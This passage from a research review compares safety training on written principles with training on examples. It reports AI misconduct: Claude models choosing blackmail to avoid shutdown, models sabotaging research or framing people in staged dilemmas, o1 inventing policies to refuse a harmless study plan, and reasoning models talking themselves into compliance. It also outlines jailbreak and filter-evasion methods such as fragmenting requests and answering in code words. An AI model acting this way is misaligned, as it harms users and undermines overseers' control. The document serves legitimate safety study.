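The sentence contained no facts about what is dangerous, so it probably helped the reasoning models apply knowledge they already had, which Dietterich calls symbol-level learning. The refusal-trained models had the same pretraining but could make little use of the same principle. However, the researchers wrote the sentence after studying the attacks, so PAIR was no longer unforeseen. A model with this warning might also refuse harmless fiction.

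Training on reasoning did much worse against persuasion than two methods that train on internal activations. Wang and colleagues applied their reasoning method to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. Persuasion succeeded on 32% of requests with the original model, 26% after training on reasoning, 4% after representation rerouting and 2% after latent adversarial training. The last three figures represent 13, two and one of the 50 requests tested. Past-tense requests succeeded 21% of the time with the original model, 6% after training on reasoning and 2% after each of the other two methods.

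This comparison is less controlled than the one with refusal training, because the researchers used models released by the developers of the other two methods, and those models had been trained on different data. The attacks were also fixed in advance, and rerouting had failed quickly when people attacked it directly. Even so, the result counts against the idea that reasons always generalize better. Wang and colleagues blame their guidelines, which covered how to reason but not how to judge a user's intentions, and they expect more relevant guidelines to help.

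### Detailed rules, simple rules and cases

*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about the content of the rules. It likens detailed safety rules to statutes and worked cases to legal precedents. A model with a rule against writing cyberattacks might refuse to help a teacher whose students will attack the teacher's own practice website. A worked case can show which details make such a request acceptable.

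Jin and colleagues trained copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Deepthought-8B on 500 harmful requests in three ways. Deepthought-8B already reasons before it answers. One copy learned to give a fixed refusal. Another learned to reason from detailed rules for the relevant type of harm, such as violent crime. The last learned to reason from a few simple rules, such as respecting social norms and the law, together with illustrative cases. Each model wrote its own reasoning with the rules or cases in its prompt, and the researchers removed those rules and cases from the prompts before training. They tested the models on 313 harmful requests, either plain or disguised by PAIR or by persuasion.

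| Model | Training | Plain requests | PAIR | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 0.64% | 44.41% | 19.41% |
| | Bare refusal | 0% | 37.06% | 8.95% |
| | Detailed rules | 1.79% | 38.02% | 15.02% |
| | Simple rules with cases | 0.28% | 30.48% | 12.22% |
| Deepthought-8B | None | 6.22% | 83.97% | 48.72% |
| | Bare refusal | 0% | 51.44% | 6.07% |
| | Detailed rules | 2.88% | 79.92% | 39.74% |
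| | Simple rules with cases | 0.28% | 78.64% | 31.07% |

Judged by attack success alone, bare refusal looks best, with the lowest rate in every column except PAIR on Llama. On persuasion, its lead over cases is small for Llama (28 successful attacks against about 38) and could be chance. For Deepthought, its lead over cases is large on both attacks.

The results differ for over-refusal, which Jin and colleagues measured using XSTest, a collection of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. They report that bare-refusal training made the models refuse harmless requests indiscriminately. Training with cases increased over-refusal much less. Llama refused 14.8% of the harmless questions, up from 12.0% before training, and Deepthought refused 13.4%, up from 11.2%. Training with detailed rules made the models less helpful than training with cases.

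The training data probably explains this. All 500 requests called for a refusal, so a model could fit the data perfectly by always refusing. Wang and colleagues mixed their refusals with thousands of ordinary requests, and their refusal-trained models remained easy to attack. The low attack success in the table may therefore have come largely from models refusing everything that looked odd, so it isn't good evidence that they recognised disguised harm.

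The comparison between detailed rules and cases is fairer, since both groups of models were trained to reason and generated their own training text. The models trained on cases did better on every measure, though the difference on PAIR was small for Deepthought. Jin and colleagues suggest that a long list makes a model check whether a request matches a listed hazard and so miss hazards the list leaves out. If so, very specific rules can act as surface cues, and worked examples can help a model apply a more general principle. Larger models may handle long rules better than these small ones did.

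The researchers also tried putting the rules in the prompt without any training. PAIR's success rate against Llama-3-8B rose from 44% to 78% with detailed rules and to 72% with cases. Against Deepthought, which unlike Llama could already reason, it fell from 84% to 56% with detailed rules and to 48% with cases. Deepthought lost most of this benefit when it was instead trained on 500 examples of its own reasoning and no longer had the rules in its prompt, with PAIR still succeeding on about 79% of requests.

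Jin and colleagues then replaced imitation with reinforcement learning, in a method they call case-augmented deliberative alignment. Given simple rules and cases in its prompt, the model writes its reasoning and an answer to a harmful request. It receives a reward of −1 for complying, 0 for refusing without reasons and 1 for refusing with them. A penalty for moving too far from the original model limits other changes. Against Llama, PAIR's success rate fell to 20.4% and persuasion's to 8.1%, both lower than after bare-refusal training. The model refused only 10.9% of the harmless questions, slightly fewer than before training.

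For Llama, training with reasons eventually did better on all these measures. Deepthought also refused fewer harmless questions, but PAIR attacks still succeeded on 76.2% of requests and persuasion attacks on 23.0%. No copy was trained by reinforcement learning to give bare refusals, so part of the gain may come from the training method rather than the reasons. The reward also depended only on whether the model gave reasons, not on whether they were good, though the researchers had found that reasons leading to a refusal were generally sound.

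### When reasoning leads to compliance

A model can also start from the right principle and still reason its way to the wrong answer. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) studied models trained to reason about maths, science or code. Before this training, the models complied with under 5% of undisguised harmful requests, but afterwards they complied with 60% to 95%. The models often invented an excuse for the request, such as assuming that someone who asked how to steal card details was a security tester.

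In more than 85% of the cases with such an excuse, the chain of thought had already identified the request as harmful or illegal. The tested models were also right 95% to 99% of the time when the researchers asked them to classify requests as safe or unsafe. They still failed despite having this knowledge and writing out their reasoning, so giving a model a general ability to reason is different from teaching it to reason safely.

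To check that the excuses mattered, Yong and Bach regenerated the sentence containing the excuse in 102 cases until the excuse was gone. They then compared how the two versions affected internal activations associated with compliance and with perceived harm. The excuses raised the compliance score by 3.1 and lowered the harm score by 2.9, while the replacements changed them by −0.2 and 0.1. The written reasoning therefore affected the model's internal activations, at least on these two measures.

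To remedy this, Yong and Bach added 50 examples of safety reasoning to the 1,000 maths and science examples. The safety examples came from a set described in *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026), in which the reasoning cites written safety policies. They used plain harmful requests for this training, then tested the models on requests disguised in several ways. WildJailbreak, in the last row of the table, is a large and varied collection of jailbreaks.

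| Attack | Qwen, without safety examples | Llama, without safety examples | Qwen, with 50 | Llama, with 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2% | 81.7% | 4.9% | 8.1% |
| Prefilled start of the answer | 92.1% | 93.8% | 14.6% | 14.4% |
| Adaptive attack | 85.4% | 87.2% | 14.3% | 16.7% |
| Past tense | 88.6% | 89.4% | 16.8% | 17.2% |
| WildJailbreak | 90.7% | 94.1% | 19.7% | 24.6% |

Training on a very small amount of safety reasoning also helped against kinds of attacks it didn't include, though it helped least against the most varied collection. More of the same data added little. Training on all 1,000 safety examples lowered the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on Llama only to 21.4%. Yong and Bach conclude that safety reasoning should cover adversarial requests as well as plain ones. RECAP, a method that trains models using flawed reasoning, lowered the WildJailbreak rate to 11.3%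 in the same comparison.

It's less clear that the reasoning caused the improvement. About 37% of the repaired Qwen model's safe responses still contained an excuse for complying, even though the model refused. Yong and Bach found that training had lowered the model's general tendency to comply. Training on 50 bare refusals might have done the same, but they did not test this.

### The same answers with the reasoning removed

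Wang, Tu and colleagues made the missing comparison with the full set of 1,000 examples. To build the set, they had gathered about 41,000 harmful requests and written a policy for each of eight types of harm. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, answered each request with the relevant policy in its prompt. GPT-4o scored the responses for safety, relevance to the policy and sound reasoning, and the researchers chose a varied 1,000 from those with full marks. They then made a second version by deleting the reasoning and keeping the answers.

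The table gives the share of WildJailbreak requests that drew an unsafe response.

| Model | Before training | Answers with reasoning | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model, Qwen 1.5B | 46.8% | 15.2% | 36.8% |
| Reasoning model, Qwen 7B | 50.0% | 12.4% | 33.6% |
| Reasoning model, Llama 8B | 46.8% | 7.2% | 17.2% |
| Ordinary model, Qwen 1.5B | 39.6% | 10.4% | 7.2% |
| Ordinary model, Qwen 7B | 42.8% | 11.2% | 5.2% |
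| Ordinary model, Llama 8B | 26.8% | 12.8% | 0.4% |

Reasons helped all three reasoning models, but all three ordinary models did worse with them. If reasons taught a better rule regardless of the model, they should have helped both groups. Wang, Tu and colleagues suggest that training works best when the examples match the way a model already responds, and that an unfamiliar style of reasoning may disturb an ordinary model's safety training. This explanation would also fit Jin and colleagues' finding that rules in the prompt helped Deepthought and harmed Llama.

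The comparison of ordinary models didn't check for over-refusal. A model that responds unsafely to only 0.4% of attacks may have learned to refuse too readily. Training with the reasoning also caused over-refusal. Two reasoning models trained on the original set answered only 68.9% of the harmless questions in XSTest on average. Adding harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones raised this to 78.1%, but lowered the average safety score from 94.0% to 90.3%. Even with policies and reasons in the training text, the models needed contrasting examples to learn where the rule stops applying.

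### Checking a draft answer

A disguised request may look harmless even when answering it would be dangerous. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains models with a method called Answer-Then-Check. The model summarises the answer it would give, checks that summary against safety policies, and only then writes the response the user sees. The summary turns an unfamiliar request into something closer to what the policies describe.

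The training set had about 80,000 examples, both harmful and harmless. Cao and colleagues used a model without safety training to write drafts for the harmful requests, and another model wrote the checks. Many of the requests came from WildJailbreak, and others came from PAIR and two other kinds of attack. The main comparison for this report is with a model that had large-scale adversarial example training on WildJailbreak's own 262,000 examples, which have answers but no drafts or checks.

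The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Neither training set included attacks from TAP or ReNeLLM, two automated methods that adapt to the target model. The last row is an average over three collections of harmless requests.

| Measure | Original model | Attacks with answers | Answer-Then-Check | Answer-Then-Check with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR success | 73.8% | 67.1% | 30.4% | 3.2% |
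| TAP success | 57.5% | 39.6% | 15.0% | 0.3% |
| ReNeLLM success | 33.9% | 32.3% | 11.8% | 0.3% |
| Over-refusal | 6.7% | 7.7% | 5.0% | 3.2% |

Answer-Then-Check lowered both attack success and over-refusal, so a greater readiness to refuse can't explain the improvement. Part of its lead could have come from the extra kinds of attack in its training set. Cao and colleagues tested this by training a copy on only the 63,000 examples from WildJailbreak. This copy still resisted several attacks better than the model trained on all 262,000 examples without checks. The copy trained on more kinds of attack did even better against TAP and ReNeLLM, so both the checks and the variety of the examples contributed.

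Reinforcement learning improved the results further, but the model trained on attacks with answers didn't receive it, so the last column doesn't separate the effect of the check from that of the extra training. Llama Guard, the safety classifier that supplied part of the reward, also judged the attacks in the table. Two other automated judges gave similarly high marks, so the model probably hadn't just learned to satisfy Llama Guard.

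Cao and colleagues also built their own version of deliberative alignment, in which the model reasons about policies without drafting an answer first. On two sets of attacks, its average attack success rate was about 10%, compared with 6.7% for Answer-Then-Check before reinforcement learning. Its over-refusal rate was 7.6%, compared with 7.1% for Answer-Then-Check. Both differences are small, and the Answer-Then-Check training set included both kinds of attack, so the benefit of drafting before checking is less certain than the benefit of checking at all.

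As in Yong and Bach's experiment, a small amount of data had a large effect. In a smaller set of tests, 500 examples gave results comparable to the full 80,000. But the method makes responses longer. On maths problems, the Llama model's average response grew from 834 tokens to 1,124. A variant trained to skip the check on ordinary questions avoided this and was about as safe. The hidden draft can also contain harmful material, so a developer has to keep it from the user or, as in the reinforcement learning version, train the model to write safe drafts.

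In *More Thinking, Less Talking*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) try to give a model the benefit of safety reasoning without having it write the reasoning out. They argue that a small change to the model's feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately, can approximate the effect of written reasoning on its answer. They train the layers to make that change, so the model reaches its decision directly. They report an attack success rate 43% lower than with strong baselines. If learned reasoning produced this gain, a model can benefit from reasons in training without using extra computation on each answer.

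### What else changes along with the reasons

The models that learned to reason were given a principle, but they also got longer training text and did more computation before answering. A stronger model often wrote that text, and a page of its reasoning passes on much more of its ability than a one-line refusal does. The text also gives particular reasons, and only this difference concerns what the principle says. The table shows how far each comparison controls for these differences.

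| Comparison | Equal length of training text | No stronger teacher | Equal computation at answer time | Different content compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: refusals or guidelines | No | No | No | Partly: guidelines added in stages |
| Jin and colleagues: refusals, rules or cases | No | Yes, apart from filtering | No | Yes: detailed rules or cases |
| Wang, Tu and colleagues: reasoning kept or removed | No | No | No | Partly: a separate data set without cited policies |
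| Cao and colleagues: answers or checked drafts | No | No | No | Partly: policy reasoning without a draft |

The amount of training text has its own effects. In the guideline experiment, the smaller Llama model trained on the small data set solved 8% of grade-school maths problems after refusal training and 67% after reasoning training. The reasoning-trained model had evidently learned to work through problems in general. With the large data set, the scores were 63% and 68%, yet the reasoning-trained model was still far harder to attack. Better general problem solving is therefore unlikely to explain most of the difference in resistance to attack.

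The teacher model may explain more of the gain. Jin and colleagues trained models to imitate reasoning the models had written themselves, and the gains were much smaller than those Wang and colleagues obtained with reasoning from GPT-4o. The two experiments also differed in the number of examples and in the starting models, so the comparison is only weak evidence. Training one copy of Llama on GPT-4o's reasoning and another on Llama's own, with the same requests and rules, would measure the teacher's contribution.

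Extra computation at answer time can't be the whole explanation either. Step-by-step reasoning without safety checks hardly helped against jailbreak templates, and reasoning about maths made models less safe. Among the ordinary models in the *STAR-1* comparison, those trained to write more before answering were easier to attack. Extra computation seems to help when the model uses it to check for harm.

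That makes content important, but there is less evidence about it. Wang, Tu and colleagues compared their examples with 1,000 from SafeChain, a data set whose reasoning doesn't cite policies. Their examples produced safety scores 25 points higher on average across two models, but the two sets also contained different requests. When they replaced their best examples with lower-scoring ones, the lead shrank to about 13 points, so writing quality accounted for much of the difference.

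Ludan and colleagues used a stricter control with GPT-3, shuffling explanations among examples with the same answer. A similar control here could pair each harmful request with the reasoning for a different one. The training text would keep the same length, style, teacher and final refusal, and the model would still write a chain of thought before answering. If this model resisted new attacks nearly as well as one trained on the correct reasoning, the principles would have contributed little. None of the four comparisons in the table included a model trained on mismatched reasoning. They also included too few trained copies to rule out luck in the starting model, which Chang and colleagues found can change which jailbreaks work.

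## Commercial models trained on written rules and tested by attackers

The open-weight comparisons mostly used small models and automated attacks. AI companies have trained much larger models on written rules and paid people to attack them, which is closer to the conditions a deployed model faces. But these comparisons are less able to isolate the effect of the rules, because the commercial models usually differ in many other ways.

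### Principles that only the labelling model reads

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and wrote about ten principles.

In the first stage, the model answers requests that crowdworkers wrote to bait earlier models into bad behaviour. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers ask the model to point out what is harmful in its answer, and it writes that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When they then ask for a rewrite, the model advises against the idea. The cycle can repeat, each time with a randomly chosen principle. Fine-tuning uses only the original request and the final answer, not the principles or critiques.

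In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to each harmful request. A feedback model receives the request, both responses and one principle, and has to choose the better response. Suppose it gives response A a probability of 0.60, response B 0.20, and the rest to irrelevant tokens. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 0.75 and 0.25. A preference model then learns to give each response a score, s, by minimising

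L = −p log σ(s_A − s_B) − (1 − p) log σ(s_B − s_A)

Here p is the label for A, 0.75, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts a difference in scores into a probability. The loss is lowest when A scores about 1.1 more than B, because σ(1.1) is about 0.75. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the assistant to write responses that score well. Humans still label the comparisons for helpfulness.

The principles therefore shape the labels but don't appear in the assistant's training text. Some reasons do appear there, because many of the revised answers explain the refusal, as the wifi answer does. Bai and colleagues wanted these explanations because their previous assistant had learned to avoid answering difficult requests after crowdworkers rewarded evasive answers.

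Crowdworkers compared the resulting 52-billion-parameter models with models trained on human labels for harm, and judged the models trained on AI labels less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. Asking for a critique before the rewrite also worked better than asking for the rewrite alone. This is good evidence that a few principles can replace a large set of human judgements about harm. But the comparisons came from open-ended conversations, so they don't measure resistance to types of attack left out of training.

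### One broad principle or many narrow ones

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, tested how specific the principles need to be. They trained one 175-billion-parameter preference model to discourage five traits, including stated desires for power and for self-preservation, using four principles for each trait. They trained another preference model of the same size on labels based on a single idea, roughly "do what's best for humanity".

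The test used multiple-choice questions in which one answer expressed a problematic trait. The model with the broad principle was only slightly worse at preferring the harmless answer, even though its principle named none of the traits. It was also better at detecting ordinary harmfulness than a preference model trained on human feedback.

Kundu and colleagues then used the broad-principle model to train an assistant. Crowdworkers found it almost as helpful and harmless as an assistant trained on a longer list of principles aimed at ordinary harms, such as toxic language and illegal advice. It was also much less likely to say it wanted power. The longer list had worked on the harms it covered, but the broad principle also affected behaviour outside that list.

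The feedback model needs background knowledge to work out what "best for humanity" means for each pair of answers, just as the functional definition of a cup is useless without knowledge about handles and flat bottoms. As this would predict, the ability to recognise many of the traits appeared only in larger models. Relying on the model's interpretation also gives the developer less control. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) explains that the model fills in a vague principle from its training data, which may favour some perspectives in ways that are hard to notice before release. Kundu and colleagues found that specific principles still gave finer control over particular harms.

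Jin and colleagues, by contrast, got better results from simple rules with cases than from detailed rules. Their small models had to learn to reason from the rules, whereas Kundu and colleagues used a large feedback model for that reasoning. Neither result settles how detailed a spec should be. The multiple-choice questions also measured what a model prefers to state when nobody is trying to trick it.

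### Teaching a model to recall the rules

OpenAI used deliberative alignment to train o1, a reasoning model from December 2024, and later models in the same series. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024), who developed the method, say many safety failures happen because models have to respond immediately, even to difficult requests, and have to infer the rules from labelled examples. They argue that inferring rules this way makes it hard for a model to generalize to unfamiliar situations and attacks.

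The developers begin with a reasoning model that has had no safety training. They sort safety-related prompts into categories and put the part of the spec relevant to each category into the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the spec, followed by an answer. A grader, another language model with access to the spec, scores the results, and the developers keep the high-scoring ones. They then delete the spec from the prompts.

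The developers sample z, the reasoning and answer, from p_base(z | x, s), where x is the user's prompt and s is the spec. Supervised fine-tuning then raises p_θ(z | x), which leaves out s, so the model can't copy the rules from its prompt and has to learn them well enough to reproduce them. Wang and colleagues removed their guidelines in the same way, but those guidelines covered little about what to permit, while OpenAI's spec covers both what to allow and what to refuse.

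Reinforcement learning follows, again with a grader that is given the spec. Neither stage needs human-written answers. Guan and colleagues found that the supervised stage gave the model a strong starting point and that reinforcement learning refined its reasoning.

OpenAI illustrates the result with a request about untraceable payments, written in a simple cipher. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the request, identifies that the user wants to avoid the police, and cites a policy against helping people break the law, then it refuses. Wei and colleagues had argued that safety training fails on encoded requests because its examples are in plain language. Here the model applies the policy after decoding the request, so the cipher doesn't help the attacker. However, this is a single example that OpenAI selected.

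Models can also recall rules that don't exist. For the o1 system card, a report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI (2024) used an automated monitor to check o1's responses to about 100,000 machine-written prompts. The monitor flagged 0.09% of the responses because o1 had invented a policy and withheld information to comply with it. For example, o1 refused to write a study plan for a user's university application after reasoning that this would count as academic cheating.

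### What o1's scores can show

The system card compares o1 with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that answers without a long chain of thought. The table shows the scores converted into failure rates.

| Failure | Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answer | Standard requests | 1% | 0% |
| Unsafe answer | Harder requests | 28.7% | 8% |
| Unsafe answer | Toxic conversations with real users | 5.5% | 2% |
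| Unsafe answer | Images with text | 1% | 4% |
| Refusal of a harmless request | Standard requests | 9% | 7% |
| Refusal of a harmless request | XSTest | 7.6% | 6% |
| Refusal of a harmless request | Images with text | 52% | 4% |

On text, o1 gave fewer unsafe answers than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless requests, so it wasn't simply more cautious. On images, o1 gave slightly more unsafe answers, but GPT-4o achieved its low rate while refusing half of all harmless requests.

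OpenAI also tested four collections of known jailbreaks and found o1 significantly more robust than GPT-4o, especially on StrongREJECT, an academic benchmark. For each harmful prompt, the StrongREJECT score counts only the most effective 10% of the jailbreak techniques, which makes it harder to pass than an average over all of them. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* notes that o1 still scored only about 95% on OpenAI's benchmark graph, and says even ordinary refusals within the training distribution are not fully solved.

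OpenAI claims in its announcement that deliberative alignment generalizes strongly to out-of-distribution safety scenarios. This is the announcement's most important claim for comparing principles with examples, but OpenAI gives no figures to support it. The scores on known jailbreaks can't establish it, because those jailbreaks, or similar ones, may have been in the training data. Comparing copies of one model that differ only in which kinds of attack their safety training included would provide useful evidence.

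o1 and GPT-4o differ in more than deliberative alignment. OpenAI trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason, and it spends more computation on each answer. According to the system card, o1 also inherited earlier safety measures, including training to refuse harmful requests.

Some of o1's gains followed training on examples. OpenAI collected examples of conflicting system, developer and user messages, and trained o1 to follow the message with the highest priority. In one test, the system message told the model to act as a maths tutor without giving away the answer, and users tried to trick it into revealing the answer. GPT-4o resisted 33% of the time and o1 95%. In another test, the model had to resist developer messages designed to trick it into outputting a phrase that the system message forbade. GPT-4o resisted 82% of the time and o1 only 70%. Since o1 could also reason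 about these conflicts, the scores don't show how much the examples contributed.

Comparisons between companies are even harder to interpret. OpenAI found that o1 outperformed Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on a range of benchmarks. The models differ in pretraining data, architecture and safety policy, so the results don't isolate the effect of the rules. Anthropic also uses written principles in training, so Claude isn't an example of a model trained without them. A test based on OpenAI's policy may also penalise another company's model for following its own.

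### Attacks aimed at models that reason

In *On Deliberative Alignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought deliberative alignment would handle most existing jailbreaks, because a model that examines a suspicious request can often tell that it is a trick. But he pointed out that people had designed those jailbreaks against models that don't deliberate, and he expected new ones designed to work against o1's chain of thought. Such attacks are possible because changing how a model reasons about its rules may also change its answer.

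Later tests support his warning that scores on old jailbreaks would be too optimistic. The attacker that Han and colleagues trained succeeded on 94% of harmful requests against gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model from OpenAI, before they added their own defence. The model wasn't especially permissive, since *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that it refused 32% to 45% of harmless requests that were paired with harmful ones. gpt-oss-20b is much smaller than OpenAI's commercial models, so the 94% isn't an estimate for those.

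The Claude Fable 5 jailbreak and FAR.AI's cost estimates show that larger models from companies that train on written rules are also still vulnerable. This doesn't mean the same models would have done better if trained only on examples.

Yong and Bach's experiment gives some evidence for reasoning. Their 50 examples of safety reasoning made two small models much more resistant to an adaptive attack, although examples of bare refusals might have worked equally well. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) says the base model is the source of the unsafe behaviour that remains in open-weight models after deliberative alignment. Mowshowitz was probably right that the first results overstated o1's robustness, but nobody has compared a matched pair of models to measure by how much.

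He worried more broadly about bad behavior that the spec doesn't forbid. Deliberative alignment teaches a model to follow the written rules, so it would prevent deception, for example, only to the extent that the rules forbid it. OpenAI has since applied the method to scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, but scheming doesn't require an attacker.

### Using rules to generate attack examples

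Developers can also use written rules to train a separate filter that screens a model's inputs and outputs. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built such filters for Anthropic's models to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their written rules, called a constitution, list both prohibited content, such as how to obtain restricted chemicals, and permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry.

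A language model without safety training writes requests and responses in each category. The developers then vary this text by translating it, rewording it and combining it with known jailbreak techniques. They also have a model invent new attacks from descriptions of existing ones. They add ordinary harmless text and fine-tune two classifiers on the collection. One checks the user's input, and the other checks the response as the model writes it, stopping it if the predicted harm passes a threshold.

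In this design, the rules define the harm, including harm no user has yet requested, and the examples show the classifier many forms that harm can take. Peng and colleagues needed to observe one successful attack before they could generate imitations. Sharma and colleagues could start before any attack, although many of their disguises came from known jailbreaks.

They tested a later version on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques and text changes missing from the classifiers' training data. On this kind of automated test, 86% of attacks succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with ordinary safety training, and less than 5% succeeded once the classifiers were added. The classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of real user traffic and increased computing costs by 23.7%. Refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions.

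The researchers also tried using Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the filter, with instructions in its prompt and no special training. One version reasoned step by step, and another received 32 examples from the classifiers' training data. The trained classifiers were based on a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and cost less, yet they were more robust than either version and refused fewer ordinary requests. Adding more kinds of variation to the training data generally improved the classifiers. In this setting, training on a large and varied set of examples worked better than step-by-step reasoning by a more capable model.

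This result favours training on examples, but the examples could not have been made without a written principle. The task was also narrow, since a filter for weapons information only has to recognise one area of harm, while an assistant's principles have to cover everything people might ask of it.

### Thousands of hours of paid attacks

In an earlier and much harder test of a prototype, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to nearly all of ten questions about weapons. They offered up to $15,000 for each successful report and told participants how the system worked. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

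None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. No report answered more than five with a level of detail similar to that model's. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary user traffic, which made it unusable as a product. The version that refused only an extra 0.38% didn't go through this human test.

The researchers reran a random 10% of the attackers' prompts on systems with different protections. A model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them. The rate was probably this low because attackers had reworded their questions to get past the classifiers, and the rewording often changed what they were asking. Nearly all the protection on these prompts came from the classifiers. Ordinary safety training lowered the rate to about 14%, the input classifier to 2%, and both classifiers to 0.5%.

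Anthropic continued the tests on later systems. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers found universal jailbreaks for the earlier design. Some attacks split a harmful request into pieces and scattered them through harmless text. Others had the model answer in code words that a filter couldn't recognize as harmful without access to the question.

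The code-word attacks succeeded because the output filter never received the part of the conversation that contained the evidence of harm, not because its written rules were at fault. The researchers' solution was a single classifier that reads the request and response together. Two of the attacks, which combined fragments with disguised output, also cut the model's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other, so someone who gets past a filter may get worse information than an unrestricted model would give.

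To reduce costs, the newest system first screens every conversation with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the protected model's internal activations. The probe sends suspicious cases, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier. Surface cues are a problem in training the probe too. Suppose two responses open with the same harmless sentence, but only one goes on to give harmful information. Because each training label covers a whole conversation, ordinary training would teach the probe to treat that sentence as 50% suspicious.

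Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting the loss at each token t by

w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ_k exp(z_k / τ)

where z_t is the probe's average score for harm over the last few tokens and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. If three positions score −2, −2 and 3, and τ is 1, the last receives almost 99% of the weight. The harmless opening then has little influence on training. A false alarm in a harmless response also receives a high weight, so training strongly discourages it.

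The table compares four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got a system to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. Cost is relative to the first system.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals of user traffic | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
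| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Attackers found no universal jailbreak in the newest system in an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per thousand, the lowest rate of the four systems. That low count could be due to chance. At the oldest system's rate, the same number of attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. This calculation treats attempts as independent, which they aren't, because attackers learn from their failures. The evidence for lower cost is much stronger than the evidence for greater robustness.

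Even a long bounty programme can miss attacks. Paid participants found no universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, but experts outside the programme found one using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

### Why a fixed set of attacks flatters a defence

A fixed test set usually gives an average success rate over its attacks, but an attacker can keep using whichever one works. If nine techniques always fail and a tenth always succeeds, the average is 10%, but an attacker who knows about the tenth succeeds every time. StrongREJECT's scoring reduces this problem by counting only the best techniques for each prompt, but a fixed test still can't include techniques invented after it was written.

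Retries widen the gap. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker with 40 attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and a skilled attacker uses each refusal to improve the next attempt.

Scores on a fixed test can also improve because developers have trained against published jailbreaks, even if the model is no better at resisting new ones. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break 12 defences, many of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

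Anthropic's filters show the same contrast. The best probe let through about 1.4% of harmful answers on a fixed collection of about 7,000 exchanges with human attackers. The researchers had kept these attackers' exchanges out of training, so the collection was a fair test of new examples. But the attackers had targeted earlier systems. Only new attacks on the finished system could reveal weaknesses that its own design had introduced, so the researchers paid for another round.

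The choice of language can also distort the results of a fixed test. *How I Aligned Your Model* compares harmful requests in English with translations and with versions adapted to local cultures. For Olmo, an open-weight model, the attack success rate on one benchmark rose from 0% in English to 13.7% after translation, but Llama was most vulnerable in English. Models that strongly refused harmful requests in every language also tended to refuse harmless ones. Only a few, such as Qwen3.5-27B on one of the benchmarks, avoided this while keeping attack success low.

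## Developers' experiments in unfamiliar situations without an attacker

A model can break its rules even without an attacker when it reaches a situation its training never covered. Developers usually test for this with fictional scenarios like the blackmail case, in which an agent finds both a motive and an opportunity to misbehave.

The Claude models that chose blackmail often noticed what they were doing. One wrote that using an engineer's affair as leverage could count as blackmail, then did it anyway because being shut down would end its mission. Passing such a test is therefore weak evidence of whether a model would recognise a disguised request. The scenarios are also mostly fixed, with nobody searching for the ones on which a particular model fails.

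Experiments without an attacker are relevant to unseen attacks because they provide evidence on whether reasons in the training text change a model's behaviour in cases the training left out. Examples can fit several rules whether or not an attacker is present, and some of these studies deal with that problem more cleanly than the jailbreak comparisons did.

### Correct responses with and without ethical reasoning

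Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 in three kinds of staged dilemma, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Averaged across the three, it misbehaved 22% of the time. The researchers had Claude write tens of thousands of similar scenarios, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They kept about 10,000 responses in which the model didn't act unethically and trained on those. The rate fell only to 15%, even though every example showed the right action in a situation very like the test.

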